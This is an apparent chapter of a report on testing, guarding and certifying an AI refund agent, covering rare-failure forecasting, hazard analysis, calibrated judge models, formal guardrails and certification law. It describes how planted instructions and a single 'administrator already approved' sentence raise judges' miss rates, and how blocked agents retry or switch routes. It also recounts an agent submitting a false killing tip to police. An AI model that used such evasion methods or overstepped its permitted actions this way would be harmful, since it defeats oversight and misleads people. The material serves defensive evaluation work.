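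Adversaries violate the assumption too. A thief who finds that emails no longer work will try other routes and repeat whichever succeeds, so the retailer's past incidents are not a random sample of what the thief will do next.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A small test may contain useful information about a failure that an operator can define but has never seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model can give many different answers to the same query. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Of two queries that get only safe answers in a short test, one may have an elicitation probability of one in a million and the other one in 10,000.

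The method looks at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows a power law,

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ,

where *C* and *k* are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend the curve to a larger *n*. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

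| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | −2.67 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | −1.78 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts.

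To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

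A system can also be risky when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 emails has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%.

An estimate that is off by a factor of ten can still tell an operator whether to expect one failure a year or a thousand. The conditions were favourable, though, because test queries and later queries came from the same source and the simulated users did not adapt to the model's answers. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires many samples per query. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

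### Making rare failures more frequent

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on 313 harmful requests and showed that checking one answer per request can miss a lot of harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most likely text. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

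At such low rates, the marking program's mistakes matter, as Littlewood and Strigini warned. If the program wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that never produce a harmful answer will appear to do so at least once when each is tried 10,000 times.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make it give harmful answers more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change by weighting each harmful answer by p(x)/q(x). Here *p(x)* is the original model's probability of writing an answer *x*, and *q(x)* is the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each is 1,000 times less likely from the original model. The estimated rate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer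 samples.

It also showed how much wording matters. Phi-4, another open model, had an estimated one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The estimate was 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. So even if the retailer measures the failure rate on one email very precisely, it may know little about the rate on the next customer's version.

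Importance sampling can fail without an obvious warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that when the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce, the few examples that appear receive enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. A related approach searches for inputs that trigger the failure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), it often finds none for the rarest targets and so returns an estimate of zero. An auditor who sees a zero should check how many triggering inputs the method found.

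Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need an unsafe version. They shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Like Angell and colleagues, they still need access to the model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

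*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RareTrap, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using only the model's answers. It might keep the worst tenth of the answers, generate more prompts like those that caused them, and keep the worst tenth again. An event that takes four such steps to reach has a probability of about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, RareTrap estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote excessively long answers. But its prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers state that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

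Researchers are still looking for reliable methods. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) benchmarks ways of training a model to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by ordinary sampling and training the model on them.

Someone also has to define the behaviour before any of these methods can measure it. The retailer could use them to estimate how often its agent gives dangerous advice about recalled heaters, but only after someone there had thought of recalled products.

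### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety-engineering method that starts from what people could lose. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts it to AI agents and tries it on a hypothetical calendar assistant. The paper lists everyone the assistant affects, including people who never use it, and what each of them values. A threat to something a person values is a potential loss. The paper then identifies which actions of the system could cause each loss, and turns the serious ones into requirements.

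In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that conflicts with a work meeting. The AI assistant moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. No component is broken, and nobody attacked the system. The analysis identifies this failure by starting from the user's interest in privacy rather than from a past incident.

The retailer could reach a similar result. Its agent affects gift recipients, and some buyers want a gift to remain a surprise. If a recipient writes to ask about a parcel, the agent might look up the order and reveal the price and the sender. STPA also considers how each action could cause harm if the system omits it, takes it when it shouldn't, mistimes it, stops it too soon, or continues it for too long. For refunds, the retailer would then consider a customer who never gets one and a refund that the agent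 pays before the goods come back.

There is moderate evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods. Participants in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) were 12% more effective with STPA than with failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail. They were 21% more effective with STPA than with fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes. STPA also took an average of 22 and 28 minutes longer than these methods, respectively. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, considers STPA potentially more effective than these methods for hazards with systemic causes.

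*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools used for safety analysis. The analysis found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports emailed despite unresolved errors. The paper describes cost, rather than value, as the main obstacle to wider use.

Doshi and colleagues present their work as preliminary, and one invented assistant cannot show how many hazards an analysis overlooks. STPA also gives no probabilities, and its results depend on an accurate picture of the system. If the retailer's diagram omits the bulk refund tool, the analysts will probably miss the hazards it creates.

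### Red teams, readers and other people's incidents

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. An outside team can bring ideas that the operator's staff lack, as Apollo did when it attacked the Claude Code judge. However, Eshra and colleagues point out that automated red teaming shows where and how a model fails without showing how probable the failure is. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss common ones because it was aimed at the wrong place. In the retailer's case, a team hired to steal refunds is unlikely to report the spoiled surprise.

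Wu made about 70% of his discoveries by reading what the system had sent. He typically noticed that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. He now spends 30 minutes a week on this reading, without doing any programming, and looks at unnecessary alerts, delays, how informative the messages are, and the quality of the answers.

The 70% is approximate and comes from one unusually attentive user. Still, his reading revealed failures he had no check for, and such reading takes little effort. An operator with many customers could read a random sample, which would also let it apply the 3/n rule.

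Reading the output is a poor way to find failures when the text looks normal, as Wu's fabricated weekly review did. Someone reading a polite confirmation of a €150 refund cannot tell that the money went to a stranger, so staff need to compare some of the messages with payment records. Wu also has a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found faults including a fabrication and two of its own bugs, but it also wrongly reported that a message had been cut off.

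A shared incident database lets operators test for failures that others have already had. After reading about the PocketOS deletion, any company that delays deletions could check whether the delay covers every interface. Such databases rarely record how many systems ran without trouble, so an auditor cannot calculate a failure rate from them. They also contain only failures that somebody noticed and chose to report, so easily noticed failures are likely to be overrepresented. Wu cites a study of 156 severe incidents in services that run AI models, and notes that failures there appear as outages and delays, which are hard to overlook. He would add two fields to every incident report: how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it.

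### Scoring foresight

An operator can measure how well it anticipates failures if it writes its expectations down first. Williams and colleagues fix their list of misbehaviour categories before a release and check afterwards whether an important one was missing. The retailer could keep a dated list of hazards from its STPA sessions, red teams, readers and incident databases. For each new incident, the auditor would record whether the hazard was already on the list and, if so, which method had put it there.

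The entries must be specific enough for someone to write a test, such as "the agent says a recalled product is safe." An entry like "the agent gives bad advice" would match almost any incident. The retailer will also have to wait for many incidents before it can estimate the list's success rate precisely. If the list contained four of the next ten incidents, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 12% to 74%.

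## What can be guaranteed about a guardrail

The retailer cannot foresee every failure, but it may be able to guarantee that a particular one will not happen. A guarantee is a statement that must be true if certain assumptions are true, so an auditor mostly has to check the assumptions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which guarantees are possible for a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. A rule in code can completely prevent some violations, but a judge makes mistakes, so the retailer can at best guarantee a limit on how often the judge misses violations.

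### Rules that a check can enforce

According to Ray, a guardrail enforces a rule if it never lets the agent break the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and never interferes with an agent that obeys the rule. A guardrail that blocks every refund meets only the first requirement.

Ray proves that a guardrail can meet both requirements only if every violation of the rule is visible in the history so far. Once the agent has broken such a rule, no later action can make the history acceptable again. The guardrail must also be able to compute, from the history and the facts it has access to, whether the next action would break the rule.

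The retailer's €200 cap qualifies, because a refund of €201 breaks it immediately. A cap of €200 per customer per day would also qualify, and it would stop a thief from splitting €480 into three refunds. The payment service would track each customer's daily total and block any refund that would take it above €200. It would need a clock that the agent cannot influence, because an agent that supplied its own dates could get around the cap by changing the date.

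A guardrail cannot enforce the rule "Every payment is later confirmed by the customer" without also blocking payments the rule allows. Suppose the agent proposes a refund that the customer has not yet confirmed. If the guardrail blocks it, it may be blocking a refund that the customer would have confirmed an hour later. If the guardrail allows it and the customer never confirms, the refund has already been paid. The violation can never be proved from the history, because a confirmation could still arrive. A 24-hour deadline would make the violation detectable, but only after the payment, when the guardrail can no longer prevent it.

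The retailer can solve this by changing the rule to "no payment without an earlier confirmation". The payment service would then hold each refund until the customer confirms it. This kind of rule works only for actions that can be delayed.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the data the guardrail uses. If the agent has saved a stranger's bank account as the customer's own, a rule that allows refunds only to the customer's account will allow a refund to the stranger even if it is enforced correctly.

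In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail of this kind for simulated retail, airline and telecom agents. They wrote its rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the guardrail's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. A rule can refer to earlier events, for instance by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. Without the guardrail, agents based on five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, and with it they carried out none.

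The proof assumes that the guardrail receives accurate information about the system's state, that every consequential call passes through it, and that the rules are correct. The 45 rules covered only the parts of the companies' written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. When a language model compared the agents' actions with the full policies, it flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guardrail and 5.6% with it. That model makes mistakes too, but a customer who reads "no forbidden calls" should ask how much of the policy the rules cover.

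A formal rule can also be wrong, even if there is a valid proof that a guardrail enforces it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules. One draft rule blocked the tools for finding a customer's record until the agent had authenticated the customer. The agent needed those tools to authenticate anyone, so it could never have done anything. The system detected the deadlock and exempted the tools from the rule.

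An auditor might want a program that determines whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray shows that no program can do this for every rule language. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test whether a counter is zero, the problem is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A program can check simpler rules, such as spending caps whose totals only increase or a ban on sending emails after the user withdraws access, which is a good reason to keep rules simple.

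### Proofs about the surrounding code

A correct rule is of little use if the code around it fails. An unusual PDF might crash the program that reads attachments, and the refund check with it. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

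The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. A fuzz test provides evidence only about the inputs it tries. The proofs cover every input below 64 MB and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), establish that the test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq, a proof-checking program, checked them. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

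The retailer could seek similar proofs that no input makes its payment service pay more than €200 in one refund, and that no path through the code reaches the bank without a verdict from the judge. These proofs would be much stronger evidence than the current tests of €199, €200 and €201.

The proofs cover only particular entry points of single-threaded programs, on a modelled RISC-V processor with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. Even if the libraries never crash, they may have other bugs, such as reading €150 as €1,500. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should state which properties have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He points out that a mistake in the definitions, the machine model or the proof checker can undermine a proof.

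The model that a proof relies on can itself contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, written with AI agents, about xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the proof's model of the processor.

A proof about the payment service also cannot show that the judge's verdicts are right. Proving that would require a formal definition of a legitimate refund, and the retailer uses a judge because it has no such definition.

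### The limit on a judge's accuracy

A judge can give each refund a risk score, and the retailer can block every refund that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more thefts but also stops more honest customers. The information the judge receives limits how good this trade-off can be.

Suppose all the information the judge has about a refund places it in one of four groups. The last two columns give the error rates if the judge blocks the group in that row and all the groups above it.

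| What the judge sees | Share of bad refunds | Share of acceptable refunds | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account, named only in an email | 60% | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| New account, customer's details changed this week | 25% | 4% | 15% | 5% |
| Known account, unusually large refund | 10% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Known account, ordinary refund | 5% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The groups are ordered by the ratio of their frequency among bad refunds to their frequency among acceptable ones, which falls from 60 for the first group to about 0.06 for the last. A 1933 result by Neyman and Pearson shows that blocking groups in this order is the best possible strategy. With this information, no judge can reduce its miss rate to 15% without blocking at least 5% of acceptable refunds. The best achievable combinations of miss rate and share of acceptable refunds blocked form a frontier.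 A second judge that sees the same information can help only if the first uses it badly, and their misses are likely to overlap anyway.

Better information can improve the frontier, but only if the judge is able to use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases in which the action and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted content, such as an email, in the other. A judge that sees only the action has to guess which one is unauthorised, so it would be right half the time. When Ray also showed the judges where the instruction came from, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights ranked the pairs correctly 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A version with 3 billion weights scored 56.1%.

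Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta. It outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so it has a single pair of error rates on each test set.

| Test set | Violations caught | Acceptable cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 60 labelled tool calls | 85% | 9% |
| Instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents | 54% | 10% |

The false-block rates are almost equal, but the miss rate is three times as high on AgentDojo. Ray attributes this to Llama Guard screening for harmful content, which only partly overlaps with breaking an agent's rules. A planted request to transfer money, for example, may contain nothing offensive. The AgentDojo sample included only 35 attacks, so the 95% interval for the share caught runs from about 38% to 70%. The classifier also received the instructions without the surrounding conversation. Still, the retailer should not assume that a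 supplier's published miss rate applies to its refunds.

### Setting a threshold from known violations

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold so that the miss rate has a known limit. Suppose the retailer has records of *n* bad refunds, and the judge has scored each one. The retailer sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores, so the judge would have blocked all *n*.

The next bad refund will get through only if its score is lower than all the others. If it is comparable to the earlier ones, each of the *n* + 1 refunds is equally likely to have the lowest score. Therefore

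chance of missing the next bad refund ≤ 1 / (n + 1).

Ties can only reduce this chance. "Comparable" here means that every order of the *n* + 1 refunds is equally likely. The argument holds however good or bad the judge is.

Setting the threshold at the *k*th-lowest score among *n* bad refunds limits the chance of a miss to *k*/(*n* + 1). For a limit of 5%, *n* + 1 must be at least 20, so the retailer needs at least 19 bad refunds. With fewer, the method can meet the limit only by blocking everything. A larger sample allows a higher threshold, so with 99 bad refunds the retailer could use the fifth-lowest score.

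With one bad refund from the June incident, the retailer has a limit of 50%. It can truthfully say that the new judge blocks that refund, but it has almost no statistical basis for a claim about the next theft. Nineteen rewordings of the June email would support a 5% limit only for further rewordings of that email. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates separate thresholds for different parts of a tool call, likewise cautions against treating related cases from one episode as fully independent.

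The limit holds on average over all the sets of 19 bad refunds the retailer might have collected, but it may not hold for the set it did collect. With the lowest of the 19 scores as the threshold, there is a 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38% chance that the judge's true miss rate is above 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this average guarantee from a stronger one that holds for nearly all calibration sets and usually needs more data. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the retailer would need 59 bad refunds, in line with the 3/n rule.

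The risk also depends on the number of chances to fail. If the agent can propose up to ten refunds in a conversation, one way to keep the risk per conversation below 5% is to limit the risk per refund to 0.5%, which takes 199 cases. Ray shows that the retailer can instead calibrate on whole conversations. It would then need only 19 of them, provided that they are comparable to future ones.

These guarantees do not limit false blocks. Ray calibrated 23 judges on halves of the AgentDojo set, each with 17 or 18 attacks. A 5% limit on missed attacks requires at least 19 attacks for calibration, so every judge had to block everything to meet it. At a 10% limit, a judge based on Google's Gemma 2 missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions.

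The retailer could calibrate the false-block rate instead, which is easier because it has thousands of acceptable refunds. Schirmer and colleagues did this for several monitors. False alarms stayed under control, but the share of harmful conversations caught depended on the classifier behind the monitor. That share was close to 100% on one dataset, with a specially trained classifier, and below 80% on another, with a general-purpose version of Llama Guard.

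### When a block changes the agent's next proposal

A rule in code holds for any sequence of proposals, however the agent reacts to a block. The statistical guarantees are more fragile because they depend on the bad refunds the judge will review resembling those in the calibration set, and the judge itself can change what the agent proposes.

If the judge blocks a €150 refund to a stranger, one agent might apologise and stop, while another might try to send the stranger a gift card, which the judge has never encountered. If both agents behaved identically before the retailer installed the judge, old logs could not show this difference. Ray proves more generally that two systems can have the same judge accuracy and the same behaviour without a guardrail, yet need different amounts of blocking to be safe.

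Ray also measured the effect by running an agent on the same 389 attack cases with and without a judge.

| Judge | Attacks that succeeded only without the judge | Attacks that succeeded only with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lenient | 29 | 22 |

The strict judge clearly helped, although in a larger run it blocked 78% of all tool calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 25.4% to 18.0%. The lenient judge seems to have caused almost as many successful attacks as it prevented. Ray takes the attacks in the last column as proof that blocking changed the agent's behaviour. Some of them may be due to chance, because without any judge, 45 attacks succeeded in one run and 38 in another.

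A blocked agent often tries again. In *AgentLTL* (2026), blocking a call and warning the model led to about six extra tool calls with one model and ten with another. Each new attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If an agent tries ten different bad refunds and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%.

When Sankar and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken and how to comply, the agents recovered from 48 blocked calls, compared with 34 when told only that the call had not gone through. But an agent influenced by a thief could use the same explanation to get around the rule.

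The retailer should therefore calibrate the judge on conversations in which the judge was running, including what the agent proposed after each block. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies systems whose operators retrain them until their behaviour settles. It finds that recalibrating at that point can restore the guarantee, with an extra error that depends on how far the system still is from settling. Other methods, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reviews and extends, give more weight to the old cases that best resemble the new situation. These methods cannot help much if the agent starts doing something that appears in none of the old cases.

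### When someone adapts to the judge

A thief can also look for refunds that the judge scores as safe. Ray added one short sentence to the text that 11 judges saw, stating that an administrator had already approved the action, and left the attacks unchanged. For eight judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The Gemma 2 judge missed 23% of attacks before the change and 80% after it. The results for the other three judges, including two Claude models whose miss rates fell, were inconclusive.

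The calibration bound does not cover such cases, because the thief chose them to differ from the calibration set. Ray shows how to allow for this if the retailer knows the most that manipulation could add to the miss rate. If the target is 10% and manipulation can add at most 4 percentage points, the retailer calibrates for 6%, which takes 16 bad refunds. If manipulation can add 10 points or more, this method requires blocking every refund.

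That maximum is hard to find. Each attack the retailer tries gives only a lower bound on how much manipulation can raise the miss rate, and the calculation needs an upper bound. If a red team raises the miss rate by 3 points, a thief might still be able to raise it by 30.

The retailer can make manipulation harder by controlling what the judge reads. The false claim of approval had no effect on rules that read only an amount and a running total. The retailer could likewise give the judge the account number, the order and the customer's confirmed details from its own records, but not the text of the email. The judge would lose some useful evidence, such as a customer's explanation for closing an account, and would probably send more honest customers' refunds to staff. But a thief would have to alter the retailer's records to influence the verdict, which is harder than writing a persuasive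 email.

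## Issuing a certificate and deciding when it lapses

The retailer now has test results, a few rules it can enforce exactly, and a list of failures it has not tested for. Suppose its insurer will renew its fraud cover only if an outside body certifies the agent. The insurer could mean several things by certification, each with different consequences when the retailer ships its next patch.

| What the body certifies | What it would state about the retailer | After the next patch |
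|---|---|---|
| A management process | The retailer investigates incidents and tests patches before release | Still true, if the retailer followed its process |
| A tested version | This version of the refund checks missed 12 of 400 bad refunds | True only of the old version |
| A procedure for future changes | The retailer may adjust the judge within stated limits if it passes stated tests | Still true, if the patch is one of the changes described |

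A company can follow an excellent process and still produce a poor judge, and one whose judge is good today may have no reliable way to keep it good.

### What current schemes examine

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers the management process by which an organisation assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses risks and corrects problems. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited body first reviews the documents and the design of the process, then checks whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits.

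The standard requires an organisation to reassess its risks when it proposes significant changes, but it does not require the certifying body to test a patched product. The auditor might sample the patch at the next annual audit. Assessors for HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, can sample changes to AI models and confirm that the records include testing and approval. Such a check would show that somebody approved the refund judge's new instructions, but not how many thefts the judge misses.

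ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifying bodies that forbids them from selling consultancy on management systems.

AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers agents themselves. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, sets out the July 2026 requirements. AIUC-accredited auditors examine the operator's controls, while AIUC runs technical tests of the agent and issues the certificate. Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its intended scope, false statements and unauthorised tool calls. The standard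 also calls for adversarial tests, such as prompt injection, every three months.

Under AIUC-1, a post-incident patch triggers an internal retest. The standard lists adding or removing a guardrail among the changes that a named person should approve, and the operator must test such changes before release. It does not require an outside test until the next quarterly round. If the retailer ships a patch every week, it may release about 12 patches between outside tests.

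The published requirements also set no maximum miss rate, and none of them covers what happens when a guardrail cannot give a verdict. If a tester never disconnected the judge that gives the verdicts, they could pass an agent whose guardrails all fail open, meaning they allow actions when there is no verdict.

AIUC's response includes a hypothetical example similar to the retailer's problem, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, its transaction limits, records of its tool calls, and an outside test that attempts forbidden actions. The retailer's cap and payment log would provide much of this evidence. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional.

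The scheme is gaining support. BSI, the British standards company, audits the operational controls. The AICPA, a professional body for US accountants, has partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). In November 2026 the software company BlackLine said it was the first platform of its kind to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These announcements show that companies want certificates, but showing that certified agents cause fewer incidents would require comparing them with uncertified agents doing similar work.

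UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. An independent assessor reviews it. The standard does not prescribe a fixed set of road tests or a pass mark. The developer also has to track measurements that would reveal a false claim in the argument, and revise the argument when the product changes. For Waymo, one such measurement could be how many stopped school buses its cars illegally pass per thousand encounters, whatever the cause.

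### How the law treats a changed system

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The retailer's refund agent is probably not one of them, but a bank's lending agent could be. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. For many systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment.

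Under Article 3 of the Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A post-incident patch will often be unplanned, so whether it is substantial usually depends on its effects. Suppose the bank adds a judge that stops its agent from approving loans on forged payslips. If the judge also rejects genuine payslips in unfamiliar formats, the agent may no longer be as accurate as the assessment assumed. The bank can find this out only by testing genuine payslips as well as forged ones.

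Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner in the most serious cases. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate an incident by altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. An operator that patches a system within an hour of an incident should therefore save the old version and its logs first.

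The EU has delayed these duties. Negotiators agreed to the delay on 7 May 2026, according to the AI Governance Handbook, and the amendment took effect on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

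In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device together with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes and how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022.

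In February 2020, the FDA had already accepted a predetermined plan for later modifications to Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take usable ultrasound images of the heart. The agency singled out the device in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software, partly for that reason.

The retailer could agree on a similar plan with its certifying body. The plan might let the retailer change the judge's risk threshold within a stated range if it reruns all its refund cases and the miss rate and false-block rate stay below agreed limits. The plan can't set out repairs for unforeseen failures, but it can approve some emergency measures in advance, such as lowering the refund cap or having staff handle every refund to a new account.

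### Checking which model is running

All of this assumes that the retailer knows which model version it is running. In the study of overlapping judges, Yang recorded the model version returned with every call to three of the judges. Yang had requested one of them by a general name, Claude Opus 5, rather than a dated version. In 50 of 112 batches, covering about 500 of the 1,119 test actions, the supplier served Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

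In 36 of those 50 batches, only the version field showed the substitution. The affected batches were concentrated in one of the three collections of test actions, so a reader could have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between collections. Yang had to abandon an analysis rule fixed before the study. Yang also used older verdicts from another judge that had no version or date, so nobody can now check whether a substitution happened there too.

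A certificate should therefore identify the version the supplier served, not only the one the retailer requested. The payment service should read the version field on every verdict and raise an alarm if it changes. If the supplier offers dated versions, the retailer should request one.

The version field is still the supplier's own statement. As a second check, the retailer could send the judge the same 100 cases every day. Suppose an unchanged judge gives a different verdict on 1.3% of them and a replacement differs on 9%. The 1.3% is the share of answers that flipped when Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model. An alarm set at five or more changed verdicts would give a false alarm on about 1% of days and would detect the replacement on its first day about 95% of the time. If the replacement differed on only 3% of cases, the alarm would miss it on the first day about 80% of the time.

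### A certificate for the retailer's agent

In *Safe, as They See It*, a commentary on proposals for AI certification, Brinsa (2026) argues that approval should cover a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. In one of Brinsa's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to perform example tasks on random web pages and submitted a false tip about a killing to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip. A certificate is therefore clearer if it lists what the agent may do and excludes everything else.

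The retailer's certificate also needs figures for the guardrails that are still running. In the test of 400 bad refunds, all four guardrails together missed five. The retailer has since retired the keyword filter and put the second judge on standby, which lets seven more through, so the certified stack misses 12. Suppose it also blocks 52 of the 10,000 acceptable refunds. The certificate might then read as follows.

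| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | Tests from 9 to 20 November 2026; expires on 30 November 2027 unless the issuer suspends it earlier |
| Permitted actions | Look up orders, answer customers' emails in English, request refunds |
| Versions | Agent and both judges by the dated version that the supplier returned; prompt 19; judge instructions 4; payment service 2.6 |
| Guardrails | Cap of €200 per customer per day; rule on unconfirmed accounts; refund judge; second judge on standby |
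| Cap | The payment service refuses any refund above the cap; the auditor read the code and tried every known route |
| Miss rate | 12 of 400 bad refunds, or 3.0% (95% interval 1.6% to 5.2%) |
| False-block rate | 52 of 10,000 acceptable refunds, or 0.5% (95% interval 0.4% to 0.7%) |
| Other failures | None in 300 random conversations, so fewer than 1% are harmful at 95% confidence, if the readers recognise all harm |
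| Behaviour on failure | In the sabotage test of 18 November, the second judge took over; with both judges disconnected, refunds to new accounts waited for staff |
| Conditions of use | Staff check the queue every day, and compare refunds to unfamiliar accounts with the orders |
| Exclusions | Advice on product safety, delivery addresses and gift cards; thieves who adapt to the judge's verdicts |
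| Open finding | Nobody has measured whether the prompt line on payment instructions has any effect |

The intervals account for the size of the sample but not for how the retailer chose the cases. If its staff and a red team wrote the 400 bad refunds, the 3.0% applies only to cases they invented, and real thieves may succeed more or less often. The certificate should state who wrote the cases, whether the retailer had seen them before the test, and whether a refund sent to staff counts as blocked.

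The entry for the cap is a guarantee about code, so it doesn't depend on which model wrote the request. If it is kept separate from the measured rates, a new model need not invalidate the whole certificate.

AIUC proposes that an assurance record also contain the version of the criteria, the accountable owner, the monitoring obligations and the current status, such as approved, restricted or suspended. The insurer should be able to look up that status online, because a PDF cannot show what happened after it was issued.

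### Events that suspend the certificate

Some organisations already plan for approvals to lapse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's serious risks acceptable and foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. AACI, which certifies healthcare organisations, reviews the changes they report and decides whether they need an extra audit.

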